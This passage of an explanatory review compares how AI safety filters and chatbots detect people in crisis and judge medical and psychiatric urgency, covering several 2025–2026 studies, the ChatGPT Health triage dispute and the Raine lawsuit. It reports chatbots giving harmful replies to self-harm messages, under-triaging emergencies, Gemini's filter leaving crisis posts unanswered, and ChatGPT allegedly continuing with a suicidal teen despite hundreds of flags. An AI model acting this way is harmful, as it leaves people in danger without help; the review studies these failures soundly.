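| Violence towards others | Direct | 91.6% | Direct | 100% |
| Self-harm | Direct | 70.2% | Direct | 84.0% |
| Suicide | Direct | 67.5% | Direct | 76.2% |
| Abuse | Partial | 49.3% | Partial | 94.8% |
| Substance misuse | Partial | 35.0% | Direct | 91.2% |
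| Eating disorders | Partial | 27.2% | None | 58.4% |
| Psychosis | None | 20.8% | None | 68.5% |
| Neglect | None | 9.7% | None | 51.3% |

OpenAI's filter found about 76% of the crises that directly matched its intended use and 29% of the rest. If it had found the rest at the higher rate too, its overall sensitivity would have been about 76% instead of 42%. By this estimate, its weaker detection of those other crises accounts for about three-fifths of the difference in sensitivity between it and Verily's filter.

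OpenAI's definitions name suicide and eating disorders, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain why its filter missed a third of the simulated messages about suicide and almost three-quarters of those about eating disorders. The filter did much better on NVIDIA's messages about suicide and self-harm. The simulated messages often contained misspellings, text-message abbreviations or slang, which may have made them harder to recognise.

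The labels probably also made NVIDIA's messages easier for the general filters. Clinicians reviewed the original safe and unsafe labels but changed only 7% of them. The crisis labels in this set therefore mostly began as harm labels, and some may mark requests for harmful content rather than pleas for help. Nelson and colleagues note that NVIDIA's filter also had an advantage because it was trained on some of the messages.

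NVIDIA's results for crises outside its list look better than they are. The filter flagged 51% of messages about neglect but also flagged 24% of the routine health messages. Some of its categories, such as unauthorised advice, privacy and controlled substances, might apply to ordinary questions about medication or medical records. The study does not report which categories caused the false alarms.

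A lower threshold might also have helped OpenAI's filter. Nelson and colleagues used its yes-or-no flags, which raised only one false alarm in 900 routine messages, so there was room to flag many more. They don't report how many crises the filter would have found at other thresholds. A lower threshold might close much of the gap for suicide and self-harm. It would help with neglect only if those messages scored higher than routine ones in some category, and no category is meant for neglect.

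Developers can add categories to the instructions for NVIDIA's filter without retraining it, but the study reports no test with neglect or psychosis added. Such a test would show whether the filter needs new training data or only a longer list of categories.

### What the flags are worth when crises are rare

Half the messages in the test were crisis messages, so Nelson and colleagues also calculated the positive predictive value at lower base rates. The first two rows below show their results. The last row uses the same formula with a base rate of 0.05%, close to OpenAI's estimate for suicidal messages to ChatGPT (covered in a later case).

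| Share of messages that are crises | Verily's filter | OpenAI's filter | NVIDIA's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 71.6% | 89.5% | 6.0% |
| 0.5% | 38.3% | 67.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.05% | About 6% | About 17% | About 0.2% |

OpenAI's filter has the best predictive value in every row, but it misses more than half of the crises. In a million messages with 500 crises, it would miss about 290 and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Verily's filter would miss five and raise about 8,000 false alarms. By Elkan's reasoning, Verily's filter is better at this base rate if a miss is more than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. The panel at Cerebral set that ratio at 20, which would favour OpenAI's filter. If 2% of messages were crises, Verily's filter would be better even if a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

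These comparisons are uncertain because OpenAI's filter raised only one false alarm. At a base rate of 2%, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's predictive value runs from 72% to 99%.

Verily's figures also depend on how easy its routine messages, such as questions about bills, were to tell from crises. Its filter raised false alarms on 0.8% of those messages, but on 14% of the non-crisis messages in NVIDIA's data, which came from a set about suicide and self-harm. At a false-alarm rate of 14% and a base rate of 0.05%, only about 1 flag in 290 would be correct. A real chatbot receives both easy and difficult messages, so the filter's predictive value would depend on the mix. Facebook's engineers had trained their detector on near misses because such messages are harder to tell from crises.

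Nelson and colleagues conclude that their filter is best suited to screening, with people checking its alerts. That is reasonable for a health service, where a higher share of messages may be crises. In a general chatbot that receives hundreds of millions of messages a day, 8,000 false alarms per million would leave people with millions of alerts to check each day.

### Crisis or not, but not how soon

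Verily paid for the study, and eight of its nine authors report working for the company and owning shares in it. The ninth is the psychiatrist John Torous, one of the critics of Facebook's system. Both clinicians who labelled the simulated messages work for Verily. The company also chose the kinds of crisis in the test, which are the same kinds its filter looks for. This gives Verily's filter an advantage that it may not have on another organisation's messages, though the other filters' misses are still real.

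The messages were also fairly easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk explicitly. The other 80 were ambiguous, such as "I feel like I'm always walking on eggshells when he's around". Even if all nine of the Verily filter's misses were among those 80, it would still have caught 89% of them. But language models wrote these messages to express a chosen kind of crisis. The models that Basu and colleagues tested missed a far larger share of hazards in patients' real messages than in cases written for testing, so Verily's filter could also do much worse on real messages.

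The test also used single messages rather than conversations. In a real chat, a person might mention a violent partner in one message and write "he's home" an hour later. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that filters fail more often in longer conversations.

The test's most important limit for assessing urgency is that clinicians recorded only whether each message was a crisis. Nelson and colleagues chose the kinds of crisis they consider the most urgent and high-risk, but a filter could get a perfect score without distinguishing a person who has restricted food for months from a person who intends to die tonight, because both count as crises.

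The study is good evidence that a content policy filter can miss many people in crisis, but it provides no evidence that Verily's filter measures how soon they need help. Verily's filter has a list of categories better suited to detecting crises, and it probably recognises those categories better too. It uses a general language model with instructions, so its results also don't show that crisis detection needs its own training data.

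### Another set of crisis categories

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) defines a mental health crisis as acute and time-sensitive. It uses six categories, developed with mental health practitioners and people with lived experience: suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking behaviour. Verily's list includes all of these except anxiety crises and risk-taking. It also includes abuse, neglect, psychosis and eating disorders, which have no category of their own in *Between Help and Harm*. Under the paper's categories, the message from the woman in the bathroom would probably count as "no crisis", unless a labeller treated her fear as a panic attack.

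Anyone filling the gaps in a policy filter's list must therefore decide which dangers to include. A list centred on the writer's mental state can leave out danger from someone else. The labels in *Between Help and Harm*, like Verily's, record the kind of crisis but not how soon the person needs help.

Four experts labelled 206 messages from public mental health datasets, and their agreement was only 0.55. When one expert labelled a message as an anxiety crisis, another labelled it "no crisis" about half the time. Agreement in the Verily study was near-perfect, probably more because its messages were clearer than because its definitions were better. When experts disagree this much, a sensitivity of 99% measured against one pair's labels could be much lower against another pair's.

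Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested chatbots instead of filters. They used GPT-4o mini to label about 2,000 more messages, sent each message to five chatbots, three times each, and had GPT-4o mini score the responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The table shows the share of responses that scored 1.

| Chatbot model | All messages | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
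| GPT-5 nano | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The overall rates are low partly because 60% of the messages were not crises. Grok 4 Fast's rate for self-harm was six times its overall rate. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

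A response can also fail someone in danger without containing anything harmful. About 27% of GPT-4o mini's responses to suicidal messages scored around 3, which the scoring guide describes as caring but lacking steps such as offering a crisis line or assessing immediate danger. Those responses would give a safety filter no grounds to flag them.

The scores are approximate. GPT-4o mini judged all the responses, including its own, and its scores came within one point of human raters' scores 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two human raters. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent each message without any earlier conversation, so the results don't cover risks that become clear only over several messages.

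### Tests that include abuse, and newer filters

In *CRADLE Bench*, Byun and colleagues tested whether general language models can recognise abuse when given written definitions of each kind of crisis, including domestic violence, rape and child abuse. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each found 92% of the posts about ongoing domestic violence, though only about 60% of their labels for it were correct. There were only 25 such posts, but the result supports the view that the general filters miss many messages because they lack categories for them.

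Extra training had mixed effects. Byun and colleagues trained a Llama model on about 4,000 posts that other language models had labelled for crises. The share of posts it labelled exactly right rose from 73% to 78%, but its average sensitivity across the labels fell by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the training data had too few examples of the rarer crises.

In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because Google's filter classified them as prohibited content. The main results leave these posts out, which raises Gemini's average sensitivity from 87% to 91%. A person who wrote one of these posts to a chatbot might have received no reply, so a service should count the blocked posts as misses.

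Some newer systems run a dedicated crisis classifier alongside the chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes one in Ash, a mental health chatbot. When the classifier detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's responses more closely for up to five turns. The banner can also appear when someone mentions suicidal thoughts from the past, so its appearance doesn't mean the message is urgent.

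The system in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* also takes earlier messages into account, which could help it recognise a danger that develops during a conversation. But its first classifier has only three categories: safe, self-harm and harm to others. A victim of abuse doesn't clearly fit any of them. The researchers built their test conversations from *CRADLE Bench* posts but gave the simulated patients only scenarios from those three categories, so a good result would not show whether the system recognises victims of abuse.

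## Chatbots asked how soon to seek help: two tests and a dispute

General safety filters don't rate how soon someone needs help, but a chatbot can answer that question directly. In two 2026 studies, researchers put the question to chatbots and compared each answer with a preset level of urgency. In the first, OpenAI's health product missed half of the clear emergencies. In the second, 15 general chatbots recognised most psychiatric emergencies but often rated less urgent cases too high. Researchers disagree about how much of the first result is due to the product and how much to the test's design.

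### How the ChatGPT Health test worked

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give people health guidance, including advice on how urgently to see a clinician. Within weeks, about 40 million people a day were using it, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it days after launch, when it ran on a version of GPT-5-mini.

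The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They made 16 variants of each of the 60 versions by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as limited insurance. ChatGPT Health answered all 960 messages, each in a new conversation.

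In every message, the chatbot was asked to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians independently chose the correct level for each vignette, with very high agreement (0.90). They gave 30 vignettes a single correct level and accepted two neighbouring levels for the other 30. The table shows the results for vignettes with a single correct level.

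| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the middle levels of urgency. It told most people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department. In 33 of its 64 responses to people who needed an emergency department, it told them to see a doctor within 24–48 hours instead.

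### Half of the emergencies, but only two conditions

The four emergency vignettes covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. A reviewer of the paper was concerned that only 4 of the 30 vignettes with a single correct level were emergencies, so the researchers added four classic ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

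| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

If all six conditions are counted together, the product under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The difference between 17% and 52% comes entirely from which emergencies are counted. The reviewer also pointed out in the published *Peer Review File* that 960 trials is a misleading measure of the test's size if most of the variations don't change the answers.

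ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma case show how it reached the wrong urgency level. It identified signs that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted them, for example because he could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, it often identified the condition but treated normal kidney and potassium results as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the product recognises classic emergencies but fails when the urgency depends on how an illness is likely to develop. This also matters for distress messages, because someone may write before the danger peaks.

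Remarks from friends and family made a difference only in the vignettes with two acceptable answers. In those, the product's answer shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% of responses without one. Of all 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the numbers were too small to rule out a meaningful gap.

### The triage answer and the crisis banner

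ChatGPT Health also had a banner headed "Help is available", which linked to the 988 crisis line. The researchers recorded whether it appeared below the product's answers to people with suicidal thoughts. Each of these answers could therefore provide two signals about the same person: the triage level requested in the message, and the presence or absence of the banner, which the product controlled automatically.

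The triage answer seems much more reliable than the banner. In the clear psychiatric cases, the triage answer was too low in 1 of 64 responses (1.6%) and too high in 11. The banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses about suicidal thoughts (18%).

But these percentages come mostly from different messages. The 64 triage responses cover two scenarios: passive suicidal thoughts (such as wishing not to wake up) and a first episode of psychosis, according to the vignette list in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The banner test covers seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and only the passive scenario appears in both tests.

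For that shared scenario, at most one of the 32 triage answers was less urgent than it should have been, while the banner appeared twice. Ramaswamy and colleagues also report triage answers and banner appearances for a man who had suicidal thoughts and a method in mind. All 32 responses told him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to messages that gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 responses to messages that included normal laboratory results.

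Across these two scenarios, the triage answer was too low in at most 1 of 64 responses, and the banner appeared in 18. This is a fairer comparison, though it rests on only two invented patients. A missing banner is also not always an error. Mount Sinai says the banner is intended for high-risk situations, and the passive scenario may not have met OpenAI's threshold.

The case of the man with a suicide method in mind is stronger evidence of a fault, because normal blood tests don't make someone with suicidal thoughts safer. In one answer without a banner, the model told him that his results did not suggest a medical cause for his suicidal thoughts, so it had identified them. Whatever triggered the banner did not follow the model's own assessment. OpenAI has not disclosed how the banner worked, so it is unclear whether the laboratory results interfered with a separate detector or had some other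 effect.

### Was the banner "inverted"?

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as "paradoxically inverted relative to clinical severity". Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, repeated the claim in Mount Sinai's press release, saying that alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios. Readers can check this claim against the supplement's counts for each scenario.

| Scenario | Type of suicidal thoughts | Physicians' level | Banner, with measurements | Banner, symptoms only |
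|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of thoughts | Active, method in mind | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| New parent short of sleep | Active, method in mind | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First-ever thoughts | Active, method in mind | 24–48 hours | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Job loss | Active, no method | 24–48 hours | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Antidepressants not working | Active, no method | 24–48 hours | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
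| Thoughts while drinking | Active, no method | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | 24–48 hours | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) to people with active thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 (24%) to people with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 (6%) to the person with passive thoughts. The rate was lowest in the passive scenario, where an inverted banner would have appeared most often.

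The difference between 17% and 24% is also weak evidence. Only one scenario in each of those two groups triggered any banners, so the comparison is between two invented patients. The supplement also labels the antidepressant scenario inconsistently, with "passive" in its title but a classification of active. If the title is right, the rates become 17% for scenarios with a method, 0% for the other active scenarios and 39% for passive ones, so they still don't fall steadily as risk rises.

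The physicians' labels are a better test of urgency. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) for the three scenarios where they considered an emergency visit reasonable, and in 25 of 128 (20%) for the four where they chose 24–48 hours. These rates are similar, so the banner gave almost no information about urgency in this test.

The researchers concede much of this in the *Peer Review File*, writing that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and either severity or the presence of measurements. In the antidepressant scenario, adding laboratory results made the banner more common. The paper also uses the word "unpredictable", which fits the data better than "inverted". The distinction matters because a developer could recover information about risk from an inverted signal by reversing it.

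The press release also refers to users who described "specific plans" for self-harm, whereas the researchers told reviewers that the method scenarios involved fleeting thoughts. Such thoughts alone would not mean imminent risk, but most people who call 988 are not at imminent risk either, so linking to it would still have been appropriate.

The researchers ran five of the seven scenarios on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test. OpenAI may have changed the product in between, which could explain some of the differences between scenarios.

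### The dispute over the answer format

A patient would be unlikely to write messages like the ones in this test. Each message listed symptoms and history under headings and required the product to answer with a single letter and a confidence rating. The product also had to use only the information provided and choose a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much these requirements affect the result. They gave the 60 vignettes to six other models in four formats. They used only the reference variant of each vignette, in which the patient is a white man with no remarks from friends and no obstacles to care. A physician checked that the rewritten messages kept the same facts and urgency.

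| Message | Required answer | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Explanation, letter and confidence | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original, without the answer rules | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 21% | 84.4% |

With the rewritten messages, asking for free text instead of a letter raised under-triage from 21% to 50%. Two language models scored the free text by assigning each answer to one of the four levels. Their instructions were to consider the main recommendation and ignore contingency advice. Every low score on the emergency vignettes was for "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", but the chatbots had advised these patients to get care the same day.

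The scale has no level for "today", so same-day advice must be scored as either an emergency or a wait of up to two days. This accounts for much of the apparent under-triage. Many answers were also conditional. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, getting care that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. A physician reviewed two of these free-text answers, one for each condition, and considered both safe.

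Conditional advice can be good, but it leaves the last step of triage to the patient. A person with diabetes can read a number off a meter, but someone in severe distress may be much less able to judge whether her state has crossed a threshold. A chatbot could ask her a question and reassess after she replies, but none of the four formats allowed this.

The format did not always shift results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, which used their own version of the asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in 0–24% of trials when they had to choose a letter and in 100% when they could answer freely. The researchers first concluded that natural conversation improves performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment.

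### What the reply leaves standing

The reply makes it hard to treat 52% as the share of emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss in ordinary use. It also casts doubt on the answer counted as correct for the asthma case, which accounts for 28 of the 33 misses, because the reviewing physician did not agree that the patient clearly needed an emergency department. Without the asthma case, 5 of 32 responses (16%) under-triaged the patient.

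The reply does not show that the test's format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. When given the two symptom-only emergencies in the exact format, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency department in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, while GPT-5.2 chose it in all 16 variants of each emergency. If the format caused all the failures, GPT-5.2 should have failed too.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the other models' 17% should be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on the same four reference messages, where it missed one (25%). But four answers are very few, and one of them was unusual. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptom-only asthma patient in 15 of 16 variants and was right only on the reference variant. The 25% figure therefore makes it look better than its full results do.

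The banner findings are unaffected, because ChatGPT Health was not available in the researchers' region and they tested neither the product nor its banner. Nobody has to convert prose into an urgency level to record whether a banner appeared. The message format might still have affected when the banner appeared, and a test with ordinary conversational messages would help settle that.

In a related objection reported by Pulse, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The spokesperson also said the company continuously updates the model.

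Fraile Navarro and colleagues also told models to consider separately how serious a condition may be and how soon the person must be seen. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3%, slightly above their scores when they only had to choose a letter. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 66.7%. These results come from single runs with a long instruction that changed several things at once, so they don't show whether separating harm from urgency helped.

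### What the model predicts and what it recommends

A model can under-triage because it fails to recognise danger or because it requires too much certainty before recommending emergency care. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations using the same vignettes. They asked models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the two shows how a model weighs missed emergencies against false alarms. For example, a model that recommends emergency care once the probability reaches 10% behaves as if a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

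The models were very good at ranking emergencies above non-emergencies by probability. Given a random case of each, they would give the emergency the higher probability 95–99% of the time. GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, is within this range.

Yamin and colleagues then told the models how much worse missing an emergency was than raising a false alarm. When a miss was described as five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies GPT-5-mini caught was roughly 50% higher than ChatGPT Health's, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. They conclude that an unstated preference against sending people to hospital explains much of the under-triage.

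But a lower threshold alone can't explain this improvement, because it would normally also raise more false alarms. If the improvement came without more false alarms, ChatGPT Health's original answers were worse than GPT-5-mini's own ranking allowed. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that the product may not have applied a consistent trade-off. They couldn't investigate further because the version they tested was no longer available.

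Stating the costs also worked better for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions closely even with little reasoning, while GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely changed its decisions. The Claude models changed their decisions in the right direction, but by less than the instructions implied. A service that sets its threshold through written instructions therefore has to check whether the model follows them.

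### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

Only a few of the ChatGPT Health vignettes concerned mental health. For *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) created 112 psychiatric vignettes. They chose 28 pairs of a condition and a risk, such as depression and danger to dependent children, and had GPT-5.4 write a case for each pair at each of four levels of urgency. A psychiatrist checked every case. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned the cases into messages, about a quarter of them from a relative or someone else worried about the patient.

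Each chatbot received one message with all the relevant facts and definitions of the four levels. The researchers obtained 1,674 usable answers.

| Correct level | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.5% | – | 5.5% |

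The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergency trials as less urgent than they were, always by one level. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. On cases that could wait a week, they were less accurate than the 25% expected from guessing. In clear psychiatric cases, 11 of ChatGPT Health's 12 errors also overstated the urgency, so its tendency to underrate emergencies may not extend to mental health.

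Two chatbots, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, made 14 of the 23 dangerous errors. Seven others missed no emergencies, but one of them, GPT-5.4, rated cases 0.65 levels too high on average. In general, chatbots that missed fewer emergencies over-triaged more.

For a service with a queue, over-triage of cases just below an emergency would cause the most trouble. Suppose 1,000 messages include 10 emergencies and 50 cases that need help within 24–48 hours. At the error rates in the table, the chatbots would mark about 9 of the emergencies and 24 of the less urgent cases as emergencies. About 24 of the 33 people at the front of the queue could therefore have waited a day, and any false alarms from the other 940 messages would add to the queue.

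Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about the correct level of urgency. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases, and their agreement was only moderate (0.50). At least three-quarters of them agreed on a level for only 11 of the 28 cases meant to wait a week, choosing a week for six and 24–48 hours for five. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, while a clinician and a chatbot agreed 58%. The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since the study could identify only one as a psychiatrist and they spent less than two minutes on each case.

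The free-text problem from the ChatGPT Health dispute did not recur here. In a second run, the chatbots gave one sentence of advice without a list of urgency levels to choose from, and a language model then assigned the advice to a level. Sensitivity for emergencies was 96.2%, slightly higher than before, even though same-day advice again counted as 24–48 hours. A single sentence may leave less room for conditional plans, and the psychiatric emergencies may have been more clear-cut than the asthma case.

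### Similar order, different thresholds

Overall accuracy ranged from 42% to 72% across the 15 chatbots, but they differed much less in how they ordered the cases. The chatbots scored between 0.79 and 0.87 against the intended levels on Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two orderings and equals 1 when they match. Statistical models supported this, fitting much better when each chatbot could have its own boundaries between levels, but not when each could have its own ability to tell levels apart.

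Weilnhammer and colleagues then tried to correct the boundaries. For each chatbot, they found the relabelling that gave the highest accuracy on one set of messages without reversing the order of the levels. They tested these relabellings on new messages that GPT-5.4 wrote about the same cases. Average accuracy across the 13 chatbots still available rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before.

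For example, a hypothetical chatbot receives ten cases at each level. The rule would change its "within a week" answers to "routine" and its "24–48 hours" answers to "within a week".

| Correct level | Original answers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5 routine, 5 within a week | 5 | 10 |
| Within a week | 1 within a week, 9 within 24–48 hours | 1 | 9 |
| Within 24–48 hours | 5 within 24–48 hours, 5 immediate | 5 | 0 |
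| Immediate | 10 immediate | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 21 of 40 | 29 of 40 |

The relabelling raises accuracy and keeps every emergency at the top level, but five people who need help within 48 hours are now told to wait a week. Choosing a rule only for accuracy counts that mistake the same as sending someone for help a few days too early. A service using this method should choose the relabelling by how much harm each kind of error does, and should check the level below emergencies as well as the emergencies.

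These results support the view that one detector can be enough if each service sets its own threshold. A threshold works only if the detector ranks cases correctly, and these general chatbots ranked psychiatric cases by urgency fairly well without extra training from the researchers. Yamin and colleagues found the same for medical cases. If the ranking is already good, training chatbots further on urgency may help less than choosing thresholds carefully.

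This support is limited because the chatbots were given definitions of urgency to apply. The study does not show that a safety filter's scores for categories such as violence would produce a similar order. Fitting the relabelling rules also required cases with known urgency levels. The study tested those rules on new wordings of the same 112 cases, so they might work less well for patients in other situations.

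### What the missed emergencies had in common

The test included six emergencies involving suicide risk, and the chatbots recommended immediate help in all 89 trials of those cases. The 23 misses came from nine other cases.

| Situation | Chatbots that chose 24–48 hours |
|---|---|
| Severe panic, with five days of too little food and drink and an inability to stay safe alone | 7 of 15 |
| Sudden confusion in someone with advanced dementia, who refuses food, fluids and vital medication | 5 of 15 |
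| Severe dissociation, with no food for 48 hours and no response to danger | 2 of 15 |
| Six other cases | 1 or 2 each |

Weilnhammer and colleagues read the chatbots' reasons for these answers. In 20 of the 23, the chatbot described a serious collapse, a failure to care for dependants or harm still in progress, but chose the lower level anyway. It often pointed out that the person had no suicidal plan and was not violent, giving the absence of these standard danger signs more weight than the danger the message described.

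ChatGPT Health made a similar mistake when it counted the asthma patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign. Suicidal intent would have made the panic case more urgent, but its absence doesn't reduce the danger of barely eating or drinking for five days.

This pattern is a problem for the one-detector position because the chatbots failed to rank these emergencies above less urgent cases. A service could catch all 23 by treating every "24–48 hours" answer as an emergency, but that would also move many less urgent cases to the front of the queue. Confidence ratings would not help separate them, since the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 wrong answers. Finding these cases requires tests that include emergencies without the usual signs.

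Suicidal intent and violence are also the signs that content policies cover best. A chatbot that looks mainly for them may underrate the woman in the bathroom, who mentions neither. Neither study lists domestic abuse as a kind of case, so they provide little evidence about messages like hers. Both tests also gave the chatbots complete accounts, and messages in the 15-chatbot study were typically more than 500 words long, while hers is three lines at most. Models can miss far more in real messages than in cases written for a test, as Basu and colleagues found with patients' texts.

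### Results from newer models

Newer models have replaced those in both tests, so the error rates don't describe what users get today. OpenAI has also since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*.

Weilnhammer and colleagues compared an older and a newer model in each of four families and found uneven progress. Sensitivity for emergencies rose in two families, fell in one and stayed the same in one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than 2.5 Pro's, but it missed an emergency, while 2.5 Pro missed none.

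Later models have done better in tests than ChatGPT Health did in the original study, but some still missed emergencies. In a July 2026 paper, Yamin and colleagues compared ChatGPT Health with other models, including Claude Fable 5. When no costs were stated, those other models caught 94–100% of the clear emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Out of 50 high-risk responses from each chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The questions differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the rates aren't directly comparable. These results don't include a similar retest of the crisis banner, and the 15-chatbot benchmark has no published update for the models now in use.

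## ChatGPT and suicidal users: from automatic flags to human review

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. Since then OpenAI has added human review for some suicidal users, but it has published little about how well the review works.

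### What the complaint alleges

The family's lawyers, Edelson PC, give their figures in the *First Amended Complaint*. The figures cover the period from September 2024, when the teenager began using ChatGPT regularly, to 11 April 2025, the day he died.

| Messages allegedly flagged for self-harm | Number |
|---|---|
| All flagged messages | 377 |
| Scored above 50% confidence | 181 |
| Scored above 90% confidence | 23 |

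The original complaint gave the same counts, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The lawyers allege that OpenAI never stopped any of the conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text, and that the company could have sent the teen's messages to human reviewers but chose not to.

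No court has tested these figures, and the lawyers don't explain in the complaint how they obtained the scores. They present the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made at the time. But OpenAI offers its moderation model to outside developers, so the lawyers could have run the chats through it afterwards. In that case the scores would show what the detector could find, but not what OpenAI knew while the teenager was alive.

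If the figures are right, a threshold on single messages would have worked poorly. At 90% confidence, a reviewer would have seen 23 of the 377 flagged messages. The last image he uploaded, hours before his death, showed his preparations but allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, so no threshold above zero would have caught it. The rise in weekly flags was a clearer warning, and a rule that compared a user's weekly flags with that user's earlier rate would have detected the roughly eightfold increase even if most individual scores were low.

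His own words about timing could also have misled a detector. In the final exchange, as quoted in the complaint, ChatGPT referred to a date he had given for his suicide that was more than three months away. A system that relied on that date would have ranked his case as less urgent, and the stated plan would not have counted as imminent risk under Crisis Text Line's 24-hour definition. The photographs he had sent, including earlier ones of injuries, were better evidence of how close the danger was.

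The complaint also criticises OpenAI's instructions to the model. It alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to continue such conversations and let users feel heard. In February 2025, the lawyers say, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

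On this account, OpenAI replaced a rule about harm with one about urgency, but gave the model no way to bring in a person who could act. Returning to refusals would not have fixed that, because ending a conversation stops a chatbot from making things worse but alerts nobody and may leave the user alone. The complaint's other proposal was that the system should have alerted the appropriate authorities. This addresses urgency, but has the risks already described for Facebook's police visits.

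### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

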